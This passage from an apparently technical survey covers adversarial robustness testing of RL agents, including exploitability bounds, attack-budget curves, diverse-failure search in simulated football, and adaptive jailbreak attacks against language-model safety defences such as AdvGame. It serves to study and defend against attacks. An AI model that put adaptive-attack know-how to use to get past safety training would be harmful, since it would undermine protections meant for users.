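Step 2 is open-ended because researchers keep finding new families of attacks. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies attackers that take away some of the victim's actions. In a set of small poker games, the attacker's advantage over removing actions at random grew from 2.2 times with 50 states to 4.8 times with 5,531. Further training didn't help the victims recover.

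Testers also can't pick one reliable attack family in advance, because the most damaging attack varies between defences. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested the RaC-Mono defence on Walker2d. It scored 2,667 points against Robust Sarsa and 3,108 against SA-RL, but only 1,603 against PA-AD. For the PA-ATLA defence on the same robot, Robust Sarsa was the most damaging of the three attacks.

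A fresh attacker may still behave the same way in every episode, which makes it adaptive but not dynamic. The difference matters for a defence such as PROTECTED, which adjusts during deployment. To test such a defence, the tester can treat a whole deployment of, say, 1,000 episodes as a single training episode for the attacker. Before each deployment episode, the attacker sees how the victim has behaved recently and decides whether to attack and by which method. Its reward is the victim's total loss, minus a penalty for each attack if the threat model includes one. The tester then runs the same attacks at random times. If the victim loses 2,000 points per attack at random times and 4,500 when the attacker chooses the timing, the attacker's timing accounts for the extra 2,500.

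For step 6, suppose a car earns 60 points on a dry road, 52 on a wet one, 45 on a dry road with an attacker and 20 on a wet road with an attacker. Rain alone lowers the score by 8 points and the attacker alone lowers it by 15. If the effects added up, the car would earn 37 with both, so the combination makes it lose another 17. A tester who compared only the 60 with the 20 couldn't tell how much of the 40-point loss came from the rain, the attacker or the combination. The wet-road test also needs an attacker trained on wet roads, since one trained on dry roads may not have learned to exploit the rain.

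A test needs to count safety violations separately because an average can hide them. Nine clean drives that score 60 points each and one crash that scores −40 have an average score of 50, the same as ten slow drives that score 50 each. Recovery time is the number of steps or episodes between the start of an attack and when the victim's return settles at its new level. PROTECTED's recovery time could be as long as 800 episodes, which is far too long for a car.

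Clean performance can also expose a result that only looks robust. In the RoAd-RL benchmark, Mohan and colleagues report that a highway agent trained with PPO kept exactly 100 per cent of its return in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, even though some of those defences badly hurt other agents' performance. A policy that ignores its observations would produce the same figures, so testers should check whether this agent reacts to traffic at all.

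### Exploitability and its lower bound

A best response is the policy that does best against one particular victim. Exploitability is the attacker's gain from switching to it:

$$E(\pi)=\max_{\alpha}u(\alpha,\pi)-u(\alpha_0,\pi)$$

Here $u(\alpha,\pi)$ is the expected return of an attacker who plays $\alpha$ against the victim $\pi$, and $\alpha_0$ is the policy the attacker would otherwise have used. In games with several players, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages this gain over all players, and the average is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

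Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A copy of this player earns 0 against it on average. An opponent who always shows paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, earning 0.25 on average. One who always shows rock earns 0, and one who always shows scissors earns −0.25. The player's exploitability is the most any opponent can earn on average, which is 0.25.

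Now suppose the tester's search finds rock but never tries paper. The measured gain is 0 and the player looks perfect. In general, a trained attacker $\hat\alpha$ is one of the policies in the maximum, so

$$u(\hat\alpha,\pi)\le\max_{\alpha}u(\alpha,\pi)$$

and the measured gain is a lower bound on exploitability. This is the same fact as the upper bound on a victim's worst-case return, seen from the attacker's side. Luck can push an estimate above the true value when there are few test games, so a tester who picks the best of many attackers should measure it again on new games.

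In small or simple cases, researchers can calculate the most an attacker could gain and see how much a given attacker missed. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) did this for two very weak players in a simplified form of two-player poker, using two attackers. One learned by reinforcement learning combined with search. The other, local best response, looks a few moves ahead and uses a rule of thumb handwritten by poker researchers. Gains are in big blinds (the standard forced bet) per game, added over both seats.

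| Victim | True gain | Learned attacker | Hand-designed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each attacker found nearly everything against one victim and missed about a third against the other. The hand-designed attacker did well against the player who always calls because its rule of thumb assumes the opponent will always call. A tester who used only one of these attackers would have had no sign that it had missed anything.

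Testing an agent against one strong opponent doesn't show how much it would lose to a best response. In Leduc poker, a small game with an exact solution, an agent that Timbers and colleagues trained lost 0.72 per game to a near-optimal player. A best response would have won 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats. The near-optimal player's strategy guards against all opponents rather than targeting this agent's particular mistakes.

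The usual remedy is to train several attackers and keep the best. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reports the largest gain among three attackers that learn by different methods. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten attackers from different random seeds on a fixed budget and uses the result that is worst for the victim. Averaging over the ten gives a looser bound, though in both of the paper's test games the same method was least exploitable by either measure.

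*NashDreamer* also checks for negative exploitability, the warning sign in Miles's results on CAGE Challenge 2. For one method in a card game, two of the ten trained victims had negative exploitability on average across attackers, and the paper marks this as a case where the budget was too small.

### Return against attack budget

Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to a best response. The two programs differ in how much work an opponent must do to find a way to win, so a single worst-case figure isn't enough.

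A budget curve shows both. The horizontal axis is the attacker's total budget, usually on a logarithmic scale. This budget includes failed runs, tuning and any earlier attackers the new one started from. The vertical axis is the victim's return. At each budget, the tester plots the lowest return that any attacker has reached within that budget, so the curve never rises. A horizontal line marks the victim's return without an attack. Attackers with access to the victim's weights and attackers who can only play against the victim need separate curves.

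These invented figures give the points for two defences:

| Attacker's compute, as a share of the victim's training | Return, defence A | Return, defence B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 90 |
| 1% | 95 | 70 |
| 5% | 90 | 65 |
| 20% | 40 | 62 |
| 100% | 10 | 60 |

A would look better in a test that stopped at 5 per cent, and B would look better in one that went to 20 per cent. A is better if the attacker can play only a few games against the victim, and B is better if the attacker can obtain a copy of the victim. A flat stretch doesn't prove that the curve has reached its lowest point, as the original Go attacker's late breakthrough showed.

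Researchers sometimes hold the attack procedure fixed and plot its results over the course of the victim's training. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), trained attackers earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of a liar's poker agent and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent had become harder to exploit by that procedure. Attackers with a larger budget might still recover part of the difference, and the paper describes its figures as a lower bound.

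RoAd-RL plots another curve, with perturbation size on the horizontal axis, and reduces it to the area underneath. The area is convenient for ranking but can hide a collapse. On the benchmark's range of $\varepsilon$, from 0 to 0.05, an agent that keeps its full return up to 0.025 and then declines steadily to nothing at 0.05 scores 0.75, the same as an agent that keeps three quarters of its return throughout. Publishing the curve itself avoids this problem.

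### Four rounds of an invented test

Suppose a company is preparing an agent for a two-player game. In each round, the developers train a victim against all the attackers found so far and freeze it. The testers then train a new attacker against the frozen victim. Attacker A1 targets victim V1, A2 targets V2, and so on. After four rounds, every attacker plays 100 games against every victim. The table gives the attackers' win rates in per cent.

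| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 92 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| V2 | 4 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| V3 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 83 |
| V4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 74 |
| GPU-hours to train the attacker | 20 | 35 | 60 | 110 |

Before the testers train A4, V4 loses at most 2 per cent of games to any known attacker. A4 then wins 74 per cent of its games against V4. The average over V4's row is 19 per cent, which is close to neither result, so the report should lead with the 74 per cent. The nine-round experiment on Go followed a similar pattern.

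The rest of the table helps explain the failure. V4 still beats A1, A2 and A3, so later training hasn't brought back the old weaknesses. A4 also beats V1, V2 and V3, which means it exploits a weakness that was there from the start and that three rounds of training didn't fix. The bottom row shows an improvement: a winning attack now takes 110 GPU-hours, up from 20. That may be enough if the only likely attackers have small budgets.

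V4 lost none of its 100 games to A3, but even that result allows for some losses. If the true loss rate is $p$ and the games are independent, the chance of no losses in 100 games is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx0.03$$

If V4 plays 100 games against A3 without a loss, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 games without a loss. The games also have to be independent. If both players always choose the same move in the same position and every game starts the same way, 100 games provide no more evidence than one. Games against A3 also give no information about how V4 would perform against A4.

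The number of training runs matters too. Suppose V4 has a weakness that one run of attacker training finds with probability 0.3. The chance that five independent runs find it at least once is

$$1-(1-0.3)^5=1-0.168\approx0.83$$

If each training run has a 0.3 probability of finding a weakness, a tester who trains one attacker will miss it 70 per cent of the time. Five independent runs reduce the chance of missing it to 17 per cent, and nine reduce it to below 5 per cent. In practice, testers don't know this probability in advance. If five runs all fail, a tester can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a weakness that each run would find more than about 45 per cent of the time. These calculations assume that runs are independent, but runs that start from the same earlier attacker are less independent than they look, as the succession of cyclic attacks on KataGo suggests.

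### Searching for many different failures

An attacker trained to win as often as possible usually settles on one way of winning. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a search that collects many different failures of one victim. The victim was TiZero, a team of agents trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football.

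MADRID doesn't train an opponent. It searches for starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players from which TiZero plays badly. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and keeps a separate pitch for each of 51 reference policies. These are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three scripted bots. After filling part of the archive with random positions, the search repeats four steps:

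1. Pick a stored position and its reference policy.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Play from the new position with the reference policy against TiZero, and again with TiZero against itself.
4. Keep the new position if its score beats the one stored in its cell, or if the cell is empty.

The score is an estimate of regret, here the amount by which TiZero falls short of a better policy from the same position:

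$$\text{Regret}=V(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

$V$ is 1 if the first-named side scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if nobody scores. The reference policy $\pi_R$ is not optimal, so the true regret against TiZero's policy $\pi_T$ is at least this large, apart from chance variation.

A nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero in about 90 per cent of the positions that MADRID found, and in about 70 per cent it scored within 128 steps (a full match lasts 3,000). TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and tried to score from narrow angles. It also failed to stop opponents who moved slowly with the ball, because its defenders always sprint and try to block instead of tackling.

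Random positions revealed almost none of this, and on average TiZero did slightly better from them than the reference policies did. A version of the search that kept the archive but drew every new position from scratch did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind. The search is effective because it improves on positions that already cause trouble.

The search looked for bad positions, some of which TiZero may never reach in ordinary play, so the 90 per cent isn't a failure rate for real matches. Each score is an average of only four repetitions, and an archive that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will favour lucky ones. Testers should therefore replay the stored positions before relying on the numbers. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the percentages because they give developers several separate faults to work on. The positions could also serve as starting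 points for training attackers. KataGo's developer had to write positions of this sort by hand.

### A language-model defence on fixed and adaptive attacks

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applied a similar search to language models, for which static and adaptive tests also give different results. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking and a defending language model together, a method called AdvGame. The paper measured how often harmful requests succeeded, first on prompts prepared in advance for other models and then under four attacks run directly against each defended model.

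| Base model | Defence | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attacks, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 31.6% | 45.0–61.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam, an earlier method | 16.8% | 23.4–40.9% |
| | AdvGame | 4.7% | 7.2–25.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None added | 25.0% | 34.4–49.0% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 15.9–34.5% |
| | AdvGame | 7.4% | 9.1–24.4% |

AdvGame still has the lowest worst case on both models, so the improvement is real. But its worst case on Qwen is more than five times its score on the fixed prompts. That worst case came from a kind of attack that Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left out of the defence's aims. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against the same attack, at 23.4 per cent. Some of the increase over the fixed prompts may come from the number of attempts, since at least one of the adaptive attacks allowed ten tries at each request.

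### What the benchmarks cover

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest choice of disturbances. The suite has more than 60 tasks, including some with walking robots, robot arms, a dexterous hand and teams of agents. A tester can disturb what the agent observes, the reward it receives, the action it takes or the environment. The disturbance can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change in the robot's body or a change in its surroundings, such as wind. It can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. Not every task supports every type of disturbance.

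This makes step 6 of the procedure fairly easy, and the choice of timing allows simple dynamic adversaries. One built-in attacker is a language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state. It can react to events, but it has not been trained against the defence. Testers can replace it with any algorithm through the same interface, so they can train new attackers if they supply the method and the compute. Testing against the standard disturbances alone leaves out step 4.

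RoAd-RL is narrower and easier to repeat. Its first benchmark combined six trained agents, three attacks plus a no-attack condition, and eight defence settings, for a total of 192 combinations and 115,200 episodes. Besides average return, the library can report how often episodes end early, environment-specific safety violations and the average of the worst episodes. All three attacks use gradients to change observations, and all the defences filter the input to a trained policy. Mohan and colleagues list black-box attacks, adversarial training, certified defences and tasks with several agents as future work.

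### Cost, comparability and realism

An obvious objection is that this testing takes too much computing time. Andam and colleagues' full set of attackers took 1,382 processor-hours for each defence in each environment. Testing eight methods in three environments took about 33,000, not counting the extra tests used to choose the agents. Training one of the defended agents took only two to three hours. Few university groups can use hundreds of times more computing time to test a method than to train an agent with it.

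However, most bad defences fail long before the full test. Andam and colleagues first ran 40 Robust Sarsa attackers against each candidate and discarded the weak ones. Based on the average processor time for those attackers, this screening takes about 16 processor-hours, or roughly 1 per cent of the time needed for the full test. One reliable success is enough to refute a claim of robustness, so only defences that survive the screening need the full test. A group that can't afford the full test can still publish its budget curve up to the largest budget it tested, and claim robustness only up to that budget.

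Defences are harder to compare when each one meets a different attacker, because a higher return may mean a better defence or a worse attacker. A fixed set of attacks avoids this problem, so it is worth keeping as one part of the test. For the rest, testers can let the attackers differ but give each defence the same attack families, number of runs and compute. They can then run every attacker against every defence it can be used on and take the lowest return for each defence. An attacker developed against one defence can improve the bound for another, as happened with KataGo's December 2023 network.

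Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good attacks. In the poker results, a method that worked against one victim could fail against another, and the same was true of attack settings in the robot tests. If two defences score similarly, the test often can't separate them. A large difference that persists across several attack families and seeds is much more convincing.

Some researchers also object that these attackers are unrealistically strong, as Liu and colleagues did when they proposed PROTECTED. A real attacker may also lack access to the agent's weights or get only a few attempts. Preparing for an attack that nobody can carry out may reduce ordinary performance for no benefit.

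The threat model should state those limits so readers can dispute them. If the designers think an attacker will get 1,000 games against the victim, they can mark that point on the budget curve and extend the curve past it. The rest of the curve shows what happens if they are wrong, for instance because someone leaks the weights. It also covers attackers who don't need to repeat the search, such as the Go expert who copied the large-ring attack without computer help.
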